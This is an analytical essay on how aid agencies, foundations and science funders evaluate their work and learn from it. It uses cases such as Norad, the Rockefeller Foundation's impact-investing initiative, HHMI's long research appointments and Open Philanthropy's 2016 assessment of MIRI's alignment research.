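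One sign of failure is that evaluators keep finding the same problems, as they did in Vietnam. Norad's evaluators complained in the early 1980s, and again in the 2010s, that poor records made it hard to know what Norwegian aid had achieved. Programme staff may have had a good reason for not fixing this, since some found the existing paperwork a considerable burden, but in that case the agency should have recorded that it had considered the criticism and rejected it. A Swedish report from 2006 listed under "lessons learned" that staff had missed chances to influence policy by not using the lessons of earlier pilot projects.

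The statement "we learned the importance of local ownership" is compatible with anything the organisation does next, but a recorded change of plan can be checked against what happened. For example, a health charity might write that an evaluation in March found nurses were leaving because their wages came late. In response, it says, it cancelled a training course in June and spent the money on fixing the payroll. The claim is false if the course went ahead, if the charity had already cancelled it in February, or if staff had known about the late wages for years. A sceptic could also ask whether the charity had lost the money for the course anyway.

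Funders should check whether managers responded to an evaluation's findings, rather than whether they followed its recommendations. Many of the recommendations that Reinertsen and colleagues read were poor, and a manager who ignored them may have shown good judgement. Some findings support the existing plan, and the right response to those is to carry on with it.

A funder could choose ten findings at random from those that went against an organisation's plans, and ask what happened after each. The chance that none of the ten led to a change is about 0.1% if the organisation acts on half of such findings, and about 35% if it acts on one in ten. If none had led to a change, that would therefore be strong evidence that the organisation rarely learns from evaluations, unless it had written down good reasons for rejecting the findings.

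### Dividing up the two jobs

Toulemonde's description of the two kinds of evaluation makes a good case for separating them. Evaluations for accountability tend to focus on the largest sums of money and cover every standard criterion, while those for learning try to answer one hard question in time for a decision. Sweden partly divided the work this way between 2006 and 2013, when an agency outside Sida evaluated Swedish aid. One official told Reinertsen and colleagues that this had let Sida's own evaluators concentrate more on learning.

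Separating evaluations for learning from evaluations for accountability costs money, because two teams may have to study the same project. It also reduces openness. Reinertsen and colleagues suggest that publishing a report can be counterproductive when its purpose is internal learning, which is probably true. But an agency could then keep its failures in private reports and publish only its successes. Staff also won't speak freely if the manager who reads the private report sets their budget.

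Independent evaluators have less reason to hide failures, but hiring consultants doesn't guarantee independence. Lindkvist and Kennedy-Chouane point out that consultants who want more work from an agency may look for findings it will like, and that the agency still chooses the questions. For evaluations that outsiders will use to hold an agency to account, they want both those who commission the work and those who carry it out to be independent. However, an evaluation office outside the agency misses internal documents and daily conversations. When the aim is improvement, involving the people who will use the findings may do more for an evaluation's credibility than independence.

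Managers can exploit this. Indran Naidoo, then head of the independent evaluation office at the UN Development Programme, wrote in the European Evaluation Society's newsletter that agency heads usually prefer evaluators to report to them, and often argue that too much accountability inhibits learning. Naidoo had an interest in defending his own office, but his warning is fair. An appeal to learning can protect an organisation from scrutiny, much as an appeal to complexity can.

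Toulemonde would prefer to hold agencies accountable for learning. Each year an agency would report which gaps in its knowledge it had identified, what it had done to fill them, and how it had acted on the answers. Trained auditors could check this more easily than who caused a fall in poverty, and the records that adaptive rigour requires would help them. Staff could admit that a project had failed without losing credit, provided they did something about it.

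But as with adaptive rigour, an agency could do all this and still help nobody. It could also choose easy questions, since filling a small gap looks better than failing to fill a large one. I think funders should judge staff mainly by how they respond to evidence, and have an independent office check the results of a random sample of projects. The office would need to report on the programme as a whole, so that staff who had been honest about a bad result weren't put at risk by it.

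Norway already keeps some of the records needed to judge how staff respond to evaluations. Norad publishes each evaluation with its recommendations, the ministry's reply and a later progress report. If the ministry also published its plans before each evaluation began, readers could see which findings had changed those plans.

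## American foundations and emergent strategy

Norwegians can look up what their ministry did about an aid evaluation, but American foundations, which give away private fortunes, don't have to publish their evaluations. In 1999 the business professor Michael Porter and the consultant Mark Kramer argued in *Harvard Business Review* that foundations should plan their giving more carefully. They wanted each foundation to choose a few clear goals, research them thoroughly, form a hypothesis about how to reach them, and learn from the results. This approach became known as strategic philanthropy, which usually uses logic models, data and rigorous evaluation.

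Kramer co-founded FSG, a consulting firm that helped spread the approach. By 2014, Kramer and two other FSG directors thought much of their advice didn't suit the hardest problems.

### From prediction to emergence

In *Strategic Philanthropy for a Complex World*, Kania, Kramer and Russell (2014) wrote that they had watched funders struggle, and often fail, to reach ambitious goals. They blamed the assumption that results follow from a linear chain of causes that a funder can predict, attribute and repeat. They argued that logic models led funders to overlook how charities, companies and governments affect one another, and that multi-year plans locked funders into goals that might stop making sense.

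Like many writers on complexity, they divided problems into simple, complicated and complex. Giving money to a poor school is simple, in their view, and improving its teachers is complicated. Raising achievement across a whole school system is complex, because it also depends on families, local economies and nutrition. They thought strategic philanthropy worked well for simple and complicated problems, which by their account receive the vast majority of foundation money.

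For complex problems they proposed emergent strategy, a term from the management professor Henry Mintzberg. A foundation using this approach keeps a clear goal but accepts that it can't predict specific outcomes, and changes its plans as it learns. It makes those plans with other organisations ("co-creating strategy"). It looks for people, ideas and events that are already moving things towards or away from its goal, and tries to strengthen or weaken them ("working the attractors"). It helps everyone working on the problem share knowledge and trust one another ("improving system fitness"). The board still sets goals and budgets, but no longer expects staff to follow a detailed plan.

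Kania and colleagues base their case for emergent strategy on three successes, although they also warn that learning from past efforts at complex problems doesn't necessarily improve later ones. One success is a network of big-city mayors that Michael Bloomberg's foundation supports. They credit the network with climate plans that are "on track" to cut annual carbon dioxide emissions by 1.3 billion tons by 2030. This is a precise forecast made sixteen years ahead, even though the article argues that foundations can't predict outcomes.

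### What could Rockefeller have got wrong?

The main example is the Rockefeller Foundation's work on impact investing, which aims to do social or environmental good as well as make money. In 2008 the foundation began a five-year, $42 million initiative to build the field, at first without a formal theory of change. Over the next four years, $6 billion of new money went into impact investments, and Kania and colleagues write that three-quarters of this growth "could be tied directly to Rockefeller's efforts". That is $4.5 billion, or about $107 for each dollar the foundation spent.

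Kania and colleagues took most of the story from an evaluation the foundation had commissioned, Jackson and Harji's *Unlocking Capital, Activating a Movement* (2012). Its executive summary describes impact investing before the initiative as small but rapidly growing. Some of the growth would therefore probably have happened anyway, which put the foundation in much the same position as the aid workers whom Eyben and Roche compared to surfers. The foundation also worked with about a hundred allied organisations, so a great deal of investment could be "tied" to it in some way. If investors would have put in $4 billion without the foundation, its efforts added $2 billion, or about $48 per dollar. If they would have put in $5.5 billion, the figure falls to $12. Either would be an impressive result, but Kania and colleagues don't estimate what would have happened without the initiative.

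The evaluators interviewed more than a hundred leaders in the field, some from organisations the foundation funded. These leaders agreed that the foundation had played a decisive role in building understanding of and support for impact investing. Their agreement is good evidence that the foundation mattered to the people it worked with, but weaker evidence about the $4.5 billion.

The foundation had four intended outcomes, but they were flexible enough that it would have been hard to say it had missed any of them. The table compares Jackson and Harji's findings with invented examples of targets the foundation could have written down when it began work on each outcome.

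| Intended outcome | What the evaluators found | A target it could have missed by the end of 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Ways for investors to work together | A new network had 42 members on its investors' council, almost all based in the US or Europe | Ten members based in developing countries |
| Shared standards and ratings | The ratings system had attracted 50 funds but took too long to use, and had no sustainable business model | The ratings system covers its own costs |
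| Larger intermediaries, which channel investors' money to projects | Slow and uneven results with investment banks and pension funds | Three large pension funds invest |
| Research and advocacy | Significant influence on policy in four countries | A government changes a rule and cites the research |

The foundation would have missed the second target and almost certainly the first. The board would have learned which of its expectations were wrong, though missing the targets wouldn't have made the whole initiative a failure.

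Without such targets, a disappointment can look like good judgement. The evaluators report that the foundation turned to smaller investors because it had poor results with large institutions. In the article, the same change is an example of flexibility, in which a focus on institutional investors "gave way" to one on rich families who seemed more open to experiment. Both accounts may be accurate, and moving on was probably right. The foundation also added its fourth outcome only in 2010, when it saw that it had neglected public policy, which then became one of its main successes.

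### The replies

The *Stanford Social Innovation Review*, which published the article, invited replies from academics and foundation staff. Several thought Kania and colleagues had exaggerated the difference between the old approach and the new one. Peter Frumkin of the University of Pennsylvania called their picture of strategic philanthropy a straw man, since few people would argue against having clear goals and flexible methods. He thought the real difficulty was "noise", the many outside influences on any result. A foundation that improves teaching can't also control bus timetables and the local economy, however adaptable it is, so Frumkin concluded that emergent strategy offers "a bit too much false hope".

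Paul Brest of Stanford University argued that problems lie on a continuum and that funders have to make predictions about all of them. A campaigner who lobbies one senator is predicting that this senator can be persuaded and will influence others. Rockefeller had to predict what each organisation it funded could contribute. This is a strong objection, because anyone who chooses one grant over another expects something different from it. Those expectations may change more often under emergent strategy, but they still exist, and staff could write them down.

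Others doubted that emergent strategy deserved the name. Mark Speich, who ran the Vodafone Foundation in Germany, thought it "falls somewhat short of being strategic" and amounted to the adaptive tactics and sound judgement that any careful foundation manager already used. Kenneth Prewitt, a former vice president of the Rockefeller Foundation, agreed with the advice but called it common sense in new jargon. He thought foundation officers should be embarrassed only if fixed targets stopped them from making obvious adjustments.

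Jodi Nelson, who had worked in international development, had heard the complaint before. In the 1990s, aid donors adopted a form of logic model called the logical framework, or log frame. Critics had long said that it was too linear for the real world, but it remained the standard tool because the alternatives were even harder to use. Its survival doesn't prove that it works, since charities have to fill in whatever forms their donors require. Nelson made a better point when she said that too few organisations set clear goals and measure them for there to be enough evidence that the approach has failed. She also noted that the Rockefeller initiative aimed at no particular outcome for people. The foundation wanted to improve the lives of the poor, but $6 billion of investment is only a means to that.

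Darren Walker, president of the Ford Foundation, was more sympathetic. As a manager at a community organisation in Harlem, he had sometimes felt "imprisoned" by funders' theories of change and PowerPoint slides. But he insisted that foundations "absolutely must focus on outcomes". He wanted better tools for doing so and more freedom for grantees to choose their methods.

Zia Khan, a vice president of the foundation that the article had praised, asked how anyone can tell whether complexity or poor work is to blame when an initiative misses its goals. Khan thought that specific predictions were essential because people learn more from being "specifically wrong" than vaguely right. His example was Rockefeller's campaign against hookworm, a parasite that infected up to 60% of students in many rural counties of the American South. The campaign began in 1909 with a survey, mobile clinics and public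 lectures. When Southerners resented it, staff changed how they presented it and made some of the first public information films. They could change their methods and still tell whether the campaign was working because they could count infections.

Kania and colleagues answered in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that funders needed both rigour and flexibility. They thought foundations were caught in an "accountability trap", confusing the real need to measure progress with a desire for false precision. They quoted Khan's question and called the tension behind it a central challenge, but left it for others to resolve. In Alliance magazine they added that clear goals, data and evaluation were still "the bedrock", and described their position as "yes, and" rather than "no, but".

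Foundations can partly answer Khan by recording separately what staff will do and what should happen as a result. If Rockefeller's staff had never set up the investors' network, that would have been poor implementation. If they had set it up well and no investors had joined, their theory would have been wrong. A board can also look at many initiatives together. Suppose a director says that 70% of even well-run initiatives fail because of complexity. That could easily explain one failure, but if the initiatives are independent, the chance of ten failures in a row would be only about 2.8%, so after ten the board should doubt the director's explanation.

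### Who can tell a foundation that it is wrong

A foundation with an endowment can't lose customers over bad work, as a company can, or lose an election for wasting money, as a minister can. Its investments can keep growing whether or not its grants do any good. American tax law limits what it can do with its money but doesn't require its grants to work. Its grantees often know the most about its mistakes, but they may not point them out because they want another grant.

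Kania and colleagues rightly count this insulation as an advantage, because foundations can work on a problem for decades without worrying about the next election. But it also makes evaluation more important, because evaluation is one of the few ways to find out that a foundation is wrong. The results agenda in British aid at least had the backing of Parliament and a public watchdog.

In Nonprofit Quarterly's *Strategic Philanthropy So Yesterday*, William Schambra, who had worked at a conservative foundation, points out that many rivals and journalists investigate business and politics, while few people investigate foundations. He thinks funders could learn from emergent strategy only through honest accounts of false starts and dead ends, which foundations seldom publish. He also expects trustees to hear emergent strategy as "trust us, we know what we're doing". If trustees accept it, almost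 no one else has the power to overrule the staff.

But rigid targets cause problems, mostly for grantees. Schambra imagines the director of a small charity trying to fit clients' varied needs into a funder's theory of change. The charity may have to drop useful work because it doesn't fit the theory. A funder that sticks to its original targets may also make grantees continue a plan that everyone knows has failed. Emergent strategy might not help grantees much either. Brest wrote that even when a foundation's overall strategy is complex, each organisation it supports needs a simple and somewhat rigid one. Schambra objects that this gives the foundation freedom but leaves its grantees with the paperwork.

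A foundation could let a charity spend its grant as it likes, and still record what the foundation itself expects the grant to change and by when. If the prediction failed, the foundation's staff would have to explain why to the trustees, and the charity would have no extra paperwork.

### Kramer changes his mind again

In 2024 Kramer and the political donor Steve Phillips went much further in *Where Strategic Philanthropy Went Wrong*, published in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. They called strategic philanthropy "astonishingly ineffective" at solving society's most urgent problems. American charitable giving had grown from $55 billion in 1980 to $485 billion in 2022, about two and a half times as much after inflation, while the poverty rate had hardly changed and homelessness had risen.

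These figures count against any claim that philanthropy can solve national problems by itself, but they provide very little evidence about whether careful planning makes grants work better. Suppose a programme reaches 4% of poor Americans and lifts half of them out of poverty. That would be a huge success, but it would only reduce a poverty rate of 12% to 11.76%, and a small change in the economy could hide the difference. Kramer and Phillips acknowledge that conditions might have been even worse without philanthropy. Anheier and Leat quote a more modest claim by Brest, that the systematic and rational pursuit of an outcome makes achieving it more likely. Testing that claim would require comparing similar grants made with and without such planning.

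Kramer and Phillips want foundations to put more money into voter turnout, cash payments and groups in which poor families help one another. They write that these approaches "lack any predetermined outcomes", because people choose their own goals. Yet they support their recommendation with outcomes, such as a 40% rise in household incomes after three years among 25 families in Oakland. They don't compare these families with similar ones outside the group. The evidence for cash payments is much stronger because researchers have tested them in randomised trials. These trials measured savings, nutrition and mental health, even though recipients could choose what to buy.

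Nelson and Fay Twersky, both by then at the Arthur M. Blank Family Foundation, called the article's picture of strategic philanthropy "an almost cartoonish caricature". They pointed out that foundations practising strategic philanthropy had funded much of the work on cash payments. They also listed successes, including hospice care, the 911 emergency number and the campaign against polio. The sponsors' side selected these successes, as it did the innovations in TRACES, so they show that foundations can help bring about large changes but not how often they do.

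Foundations say they are evaluating more than they used to. Grantmakers for Effective Organizations' *2025 National Study of Philanthropic Practice* (2025), a survey sent to every American foundation with staff, received 765 responses. Of the respondents, 96% said they evaluated their initiatives, programmes or strategies at least occasionally, up from 77% in 2017. Almost all reported results to their boards. Most funders (80%) required grantees to carry out evaluations at least sometimes, and 38% of those funders provided no extra money for it.

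But according to Grantmakers for Effective Organizations' *When Evaluation Misses the "So What"*, only about half of the foundations used evaluations to develop their grantmaking strategies. An earlier survey suggests that the problem may start with senior managers. For *Benchmarking Foundation Evaluation Practices 2020*, Beer, Lopez and colleagues (2020) surveyed 354 mostly large foundations in the US and Canada, and 161 responded. Of the respondents, 57% rated senior managers "poor" or "fair" at setting an example by using evaluation in their own decisions. These ratings came from evaluation staff, who may judge managers harshly for ignoring their reports but are also well placed to know whether managers use them.

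## Long research grants that tolerate failure: Howard Hughes and the NIH

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American medical charity, pays biologists for years before it expects results. To Schambra, a foundation that asked for as much patience would seem to be saying "trust us". But HHMI's scientists publish papers, which outsiders can compare with other scientists' papers. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) made this comparison in *Incentives and Creativity* to test whether scientists do more original work when their funder tolerates early failure and lets them change direction.

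### Seventy-three investigators

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) funds people rather than projects, so applicants submit their record and a short, broad description of their planned research. According to Nintil, a blog about how science is organised, appointments last seven years and HHMI renews more than 80% of them. Scientists who aren't renewed get two more years of funding. The R01, the standard grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), funds a specific project, and the chance of renewing one starts at about 30%.

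HHMI does review its scientists. The scientists told Azoulay and colleagues that the first review was rather lax, and that reviewers mainly wanted to see that they had started new projects with uncertain payoffs. The second review depended much more on what they had achieved.

The study followed 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995. Azoulay and colleagues compared them with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prizes early in their careers, because HHMI picks people who have already had a big success and ordinary NIH grantees would have been a poor comparison. They then adjusted the comparison group statistically to resemble the HHMI group more closely.

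An HHMI appointment raised a scientist's output by an estimated 39% for all papers and 96% for papers in the top 1% by citations. HHMI scientists also produced 35% more "flops", meaning papers that did worse than their least cited paper from before their appointment. They took up newer topics, and a wider range of journals cited their work.

Azoulay and colleagues treat the flops as a sign that HHMI scientists took more risks. This is a good kind of evidence to look for, because if HHMI had merely picked rising stars, we might expect fewer flops. But scientists who write 39% more papers will write about 39% more flops even without taking extra risks, and the share of papers that flopped hardly changed. The number of top papers rose much faster than output, so their share of all papers went up by roughly 41%.

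The main doubt is whether HHMI caused its scientists' successes or just chose people who would have succeeded anyway. Before the appointments, HHMI's scientists averaged 2.28 times as many top-1% papers as the unadjusted comparison group. Nintil points out that by the end of their careers the ratio was 2.65, only 16% higher. Career totals understate the change because they include papers from before the appointments. Even so, for these raw figures to imply a 96% gain, the comparison scientists would need to have written about five-sixths of their top papers before the appointments. Much of the estimated effect therefore depends on the statistical adjustment.

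That adjustment could exaggerate the effect. Suppose a prizewinner and an HHMI scientist have equally good records. HHMI's panel interviewed the HHMI scientist and judged them exceptional, so the prizewinner is more likely to have been lucky, and luck tends not to last. The prizewinner's later work would then look worse than the HHMI scientist's even if HHMI's money did nothing.

Besides tolerating failure, HHMI gives its scientists appointments worth about $1 million a year, and they can hold NIH grants at the same time. Other researchers may also read a paper more readily because HHMI supports its author, which would raise citations without making the paper any better. Citations come from other researchers, so a highly cited paper is still an output in a logic model. The study provides evidence about scientific influence, but it didn't test whether any patient was better off.

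Nintil also found that the contrast with the NIH was out of date. Azoulay and colleagues wrote that a typical R01 lasted three years, but they had pooled grants going back to 1960. By 2011, fewer than one R01 in ten was that short, and most now last about five years. In a later post, Nintil concluded that the evidence for awards like HHMI's is not very strong.

HHMI could improve that evidence by choosing at random from a shortlist. In 2018 it chose fewer than 3% of 675 eligible applicants, according to Inside Philanthropy's *The Sweetest Funding Gig for Biomedical Researchers Just Got Even Sweeter*. If it shortlisted forty people in each round and picked twenty at random, three rounds would produce sixty appointees and sixty near-identical scientists to compare them with.

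### Why forgiving failure can pay

Manso, one of the three economists, had a theory that predicts the pattern they reported. His *Motivating Innovation* (2011) considers a worker who has two periods and can use either a familiar method or a new one. The new method is less likely to succeed the first time, but if it does, it becomes the better choice. If it fails, the worker can go back to the familiar one.

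Suppose a biologist's familiar method produces an important result in half of all grant periods. She thinks a new method has a 35% chance of producing one every period, and that otherwise it never will. If she sticks to the familiar method, she can expect one result over two periods. If she tries the new method first, she can expect 0.35 results in the first period. In the second, she continues with the new method if it worked and goes back to the familiar one if it didn't, so she can expect 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.5 = 0.675 results, for a total of 1.025.

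More generally, let p be the chance that the familiar method works, q the chance that the new one works the first time, and s the chance that it works again after one success. Trying the new method produces more successes if q is greater than p / (1 + s − p). In the example, that threshold is one third, so a 35% chance of first-time success is just enough.

Whether she tries it depends on what her funder rewards. The table shows how many successes she can expect to be rewarded for.

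| What the funder does | Familiar method | New method first |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards every success and guarantees the second period | 1.00 | 1.025 |
| Rewards every success but ends the grant after a failure | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Ignores the first period and rewards success in the second | 0.50 | 0.675 |

A funder that ends a scientist's grant after one failure gives her a reason to avoid the new method, even though it would be better for science. A funder that ignores her results from the first period gives her a strong reason to explore. In Manso's full model, in which people can also shirk, the best way to encourage exploration is to pay somebody who fails early and succeeds later more than somebody who succeeds early and fails later.

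Manso found that exploration requires timely feedback on performance, because the biologist can return to the familiar method only if she learns that the new one has failed. The theory therefore doesn't support leaving scientists alone. The funder must also commit in advance to tolerating failure, because scientists who expect it to lose patience will choose safe projects. The threat of losing the grant can help or hurt, because it discourages both shirking and exploration.

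A promise to forgive failure may also attract people with poor projects. Khalil, Lawarrée and Rodivilov (2026) model a case in which the researcher knows more than the funder about a project's chances of success. The funder can then use the length of the experiments, their outcome and the timing of payments to sort good prospects from bad ones and to keep researchers working.

In a rival model published in 2015, Vilkkumaa and colleagues recommend funding many projects and stopping those that show little early promise. Nintil objects that the model treats the supply of projects as fixed. If scientists know a funder stops projects early, they won't propose the ones that take ten years to look promising.

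### Selling lemonade

*Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (Ederer and Manso, 2013) tested the theory on 379 people in a laboratory at Harvard Business School. Each ran a computerised lemonade stand for 20 periods, choosing the location, the prices, and the lemonade's colour, sugar content and lemon content. In a letter, the previous manager recommended a recipe that worked well in the business district and admitted to never having tried anywhere else. The best location was the school, but lemonade sold well there only if the player changed the recipe or the price too.

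The main experiment randomly assigned people to one of five pay schemes.

| Pay scheme | People | Choices outside the business district, first ten periods | Finished at the school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 51 | 60% | 60% |
| Half of all profits | 46 | 51% | 40% |
| Half of profits from the last ten periods only | 47 | 82% | 80% |
| The same, but the game ends after ten periods if profits are low | 71 | 47% | 45% |
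| The same, with a payment if the game ends early | 78 | 59% | 65% |

People who were paid nothing for their first ten periods explored the most and made the highest average profits. Those on a fixed wage could also fail without losing money, but they spent less time on their decisions and many didn't keep track of what they had tried. So tolerating failure worked better when people knew that their later results would affect their pay.

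The benefit of compensating people for early failure is less certain than the table suggests. The last two figures in its right-hand column leave out people whose game ended early, who were 18% of the group without the payment and 27% of the group with it. Counting them as failures reduces the figures to about 37% and 47%. When Ederer and Manso compared where everyone was after ten periods, they found no statistically significant difference between the two groups.

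Ederer and Manso also designed the game so that players who explored could find a more profitable location. Their experiment is good evidence that how people are paid affects how much they explore, but it can't show whether biology has enough undiscovered, better research directions to justify the cost of looking for them.

*Replication of "Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?"* (Huang, 2025) is a registered plan to repeat the experiment with at least 379 people in Shanghai and 144 in Massachusetts. In March 2026 the registry still listed the trial as ongoing.

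### Answering for reasoning or for results

In its first review, HHMI mostly evaluates how scientists are working, and in its second, it evaluates what they have achieved. Psychologists call these process accountability, in which people answer for how they made their decisions, and outcome accountability, in which they answer for the results.

Laboratory experiments have mostly found that process accountability works better than outcome accountability. Simonson and Staw found in 1992 that process accountability made people more willing to abandon a losing course of action, while outcome accountability did not. But most of these experiments took place in a single session and used tasks where good methods reliably lead to good results.

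A much longer experiment took place in a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency sponsored from August 2014 to June 2015. One research team recruited 1,850 people to estimate the probabilities of political events, such as North Korea testing a long-range missile by a certain date. The team judged some forecasters only on accuracy and others on their reasoning, using ratings from fellow forecasters and habits that had been associated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating their forecasts often. It judged a hybrid group equally on both.

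The team measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up squared errors, so a lower score is better. Someone who gives a 75% chance to an event that then happens scores 0.125, and someone who gives it 50% scores 0.5.

| What forecasters answered for | Brier score of the group's average forecast | How often their written reasons led a reader to change a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Results | 0.28 | 8.2% |
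| Results and reasoning | 0.30 | 9.9% |
| Reasoning | 0.33 | 10.6% |

People held accountable only for their reasoning were the least accurate group, and they fell further behind on later questions. The differences between individual forecasters were smaller, and those in the hybrid group did about as well as those judged on results alone. A group with no accountability scored 0.41, but that gap is harder to interpret because the team had recruited this group differently and hadn't trained it.

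The group judged on its reasoning wrote the most persuasive explanations. Readers who changed their forecasts usually became more accurate, but by about the same amount whichever group had persuaded them. A funder that judges scientists by their written justifications may therefore get more convincing justifications without better decisions.

*Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a doctoral thesis that Philip Tetlock supervised, reports that accountability generally failed to improve judgements on highly random or politically charged tasks, and sometimes made them worse.

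The tournament result counts against judging people only on how they reason and learn, as tends to happen under adaptive rigour. But the forecasters judged on results received a new score about three times a month, while a biologist may wait ten years to find out whether one idea was right. Her results come too slowly for her to learn much from them, and one failure may be bad luck. A funder that supports many biologists has far more results to learn from, so it has less excuse for ignoring them.

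### How long a portfolio takes to judge

A funder can refuse to judge single projects early and still make a falsifiable claim. For example, it might predict that 5% of its grants will lead to a new treatment within ten years. Hits-based giving usually follows this reasoning, accepting many failures for the sake of a few large successes. Any one grant will probably fail even if the prediction is right, so the prediction has to be tested against the whole portfolio.

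Suppose a sceptic thinks the true rate is 1%, and n grants have reached ten years. If the grants succeed or fail independently, the chance of no successes is 0.95ⁿ if the funder is right and 0.99ⁿ if the sceptic is.

| Grants that have had ten years | Chance of no successes if the rate is 5% | Chance of no successes if the rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36% | 82% |
| 60 | 4.6% | 55% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% |
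| 200 | 0.004% | 13% |

Twenty failures in a row are disappointing but quite likely even if the funder is right. Sixty in a row are about twelve times as probable at the sceptic's rate as at the funder's. Trustees who had thought the two rates equally likely should then give the funder's claim a probability of about 8%.

A funder that awards ten grants at the start of each year will have awarded sixty after five years. It must then wait ten more years for the last of them, so it can be judged fifteen years after it began. Awarding thirty a year would reduce this to eleven years, but more money would not shorten the ten-year wait.

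One or two successes out of sixty grants would leave the question open, since a true success rate of either 1% or 5% could easily produce them. With 200 grants, trustees could require at least five successes. A funder with a 5% rate would miss that target about 3% of the time, and one with a 1% rate would reach it about 5% of the time. But awarding 200 grants at ten a year, then waiting for results from the last ones, takes 29 years.

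Showing that the funder made a difference is harder still. If similar scientists would have produced new treatments from 2.5% of such projects without its money, distinguishing that rate from 5% with similar reliability would take roughly 600 grants. It would take even more grants if the projects depend on one another, since sixty grants to develop the same technique may all fail for one reason.

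The HHMI study needed only 73 appointees partly because it counted papers, which are much more common than treatments. Even so, Azoulay and colleagues published it sixteen years after the last appointments they studied. Few directors stay in their jobs that long, so people would probably forget a target before anyone could check it unless someone wrote it down at the start.

A small funder can't use this method. If it makes four grants a year, it will need 24 years to see how the first sixty turned out. Asking to be judged on its portfolio would protect it from criticism for that long, so its trustees would have to check the steps between each grant and its goal instead.

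## Open Philanthropy's assessment of MIRI's alignment research

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, tried to check those steps for one small organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI, a nonprofit that had spent $1.65 million the year before, worked on alignment, the problem that Resolution later took up. In its 2016 fundraising appeal, MIRI argued that aligning AI with human interests could be many times harder than building it, so researchers should start early. Open Philanthropy tried to find out whether MIRI had made a useful start, and published a long account of the attempt.

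### Mathematics for machines that did not exist

MIRI's main agenda, Agent Foundations, was highly theoretical. Much of it concerned logical uncertainty, or how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical claims that would take too much computation to check. Somebody who hasn't worked out the billionth digit of pi might give a 10% chance that it is 5. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this, because the digit follows from the rules of arithmetic and a fully consistent reasoner must give the claim a probability of 0 or 1. An AI system that has to predict what another program will do faces the same difficulty. The agenda also covered reflective reasoning, or how a system can reason reliably about computations like its own.

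Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, didn't expect anyone to build an AI system directly out of this mathematics. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016), he compared it to probability theory, which helps engineers design and understand today's systems.

MIRI's impact claim therefore required that the theory work, that somebody build an AI system to which it applied, and that the developers use it. Nobody could observe the last two steps in 2016 because no such system existed. Experts could in principle judge whether the theory worked, but MIRI worked outside universities on problems that often fitted no academic subfield, and Open Philanthropy found few people who were clearly qualified.

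### The 2016 review

MIRI chose five papers or results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. Open Philanthropy had asked it to favour work by newer staff, because a larger grant would pay for more hiring. Four technical advisors (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) divided the first four papers among themselves, with two advisors reading each paper. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student served as outside reviewers for the same papers. The fifth result, a method called logical induction, was still confidential. Christiano and Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk, heard a presentation of it and wrote reviews.

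Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and how it might make advanced AI safer. The advisors and programme staff then met for a day to compare impressions.

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress on its agenda. It also thought, more tentatively, that the agenda had little potential to reduce the risks from AI compared with other research it might fund. Most reviewers found the papers technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Together, the reviewed work was about what one might expect from an intelligent graduate student working unsupervised for one to three years. The papers were only part of MIRI's output, but MIRI had picked them as some of its best.

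The advisors also agreed that the agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, led to transformative AI within 20 years. Deep learning has since produced the leading AI systems, so that scenario now looks more likely.

Open Philanthropy had considered giving about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for MIRI to hire four to six more researchers. It gave $500,000 instead, and admitted that one could argue for any yearly figure between zero and $1.5 million. Some of its reasons for the grant had little to do with the papers, such as wanting more people with unusual views in the field and wanting to compensate MIRI's senior staff for the time they had spent on the review.

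### A bad review that proved little

Before the reviews came in, MIRI predicted that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without far more discussion than they had time for. By Open Philanthropy's account, MIRI expected this whether or not it had made substantial progress. If that expectation was right, a poor review had a likelihood ratio close to 1 and was almost no evidence against MIRI.

MIRI deserves some credit for predicting the poor reviews, since an organisation that explains a bad review only after reading it could be making excuses. But the reviews supported MIRI's opinion of reviewers without showing that its research was making progress.

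Soares's forecasts were more informative than that summary. Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, had asked him for the probabilities that reviewers would call each paper good, bad or "meh". Soares gave these figures but warned that he had not considered them carefully.

| Subject of the paper | Chance of "good" from outside reviewers | Chance of "good" from advisors, for progress on MIRI's agenda | What outside reviewers thought |
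|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities that respect logical relations between claims | 20% | 45% | Not very impressed |
| Probabilities that follow patterns in which claims are true | 8% | A little below 45% | One found gaps in the main proof, another thought it added very little |
| A theory of approximate algorithms | 25% | Similar | Very mixed |
| Self-reference in a theorem-proving program | 10% | 50% | Technically impressive |

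Soares thought outsiders were unlikely to see good progress but gave the funder's own advisors almost an even chance of seeing it. Soares believed that MIRI had made progress, so these figures are roughly the chances of a good review if it had. The chances if it hadn't are guesswork. Suppose an outsider would have called a paper good 15% of the time if MIRI had made progress and 10% of the time if it hadn't. A poor review from an outsider would then lower a funder's probability that MIRI had made progress only from 0.3 to 0.29. If the corresponding figures for an advisor were 45% and 20%, a poor review would lower it to about 0.23. So even by MIRI's own forecasts, the advisors' disappointment should have made the funder somewhat less confident that MIRI had made progress.

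Soares also listed some outcomes that would be surprising, including a reviewer calling the second paper in the table incorrect. An outside reviewer did say that gaps in the paper's main proof left its results unestablished but could probably be fixed with considerable effort. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and MIRI posted clarifications.

An argument from Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, made the papers even harder to judge by their appearance. In an email from before the reviews, which Soares published, Yudkowsky expected safety techniques that worked in practice to have very simple cores, which would seem obvious to a reviewer who hadn't struggled with the problem for years. He took a difficult proof to mean that MIRI was "flailing around". On this view, an unimpressive paper might be a success. Good ideas often do look obvious afterwards, but a reviewer who finds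 a paper's idea obvious can't tell whether it is one of these or was obvious all along.

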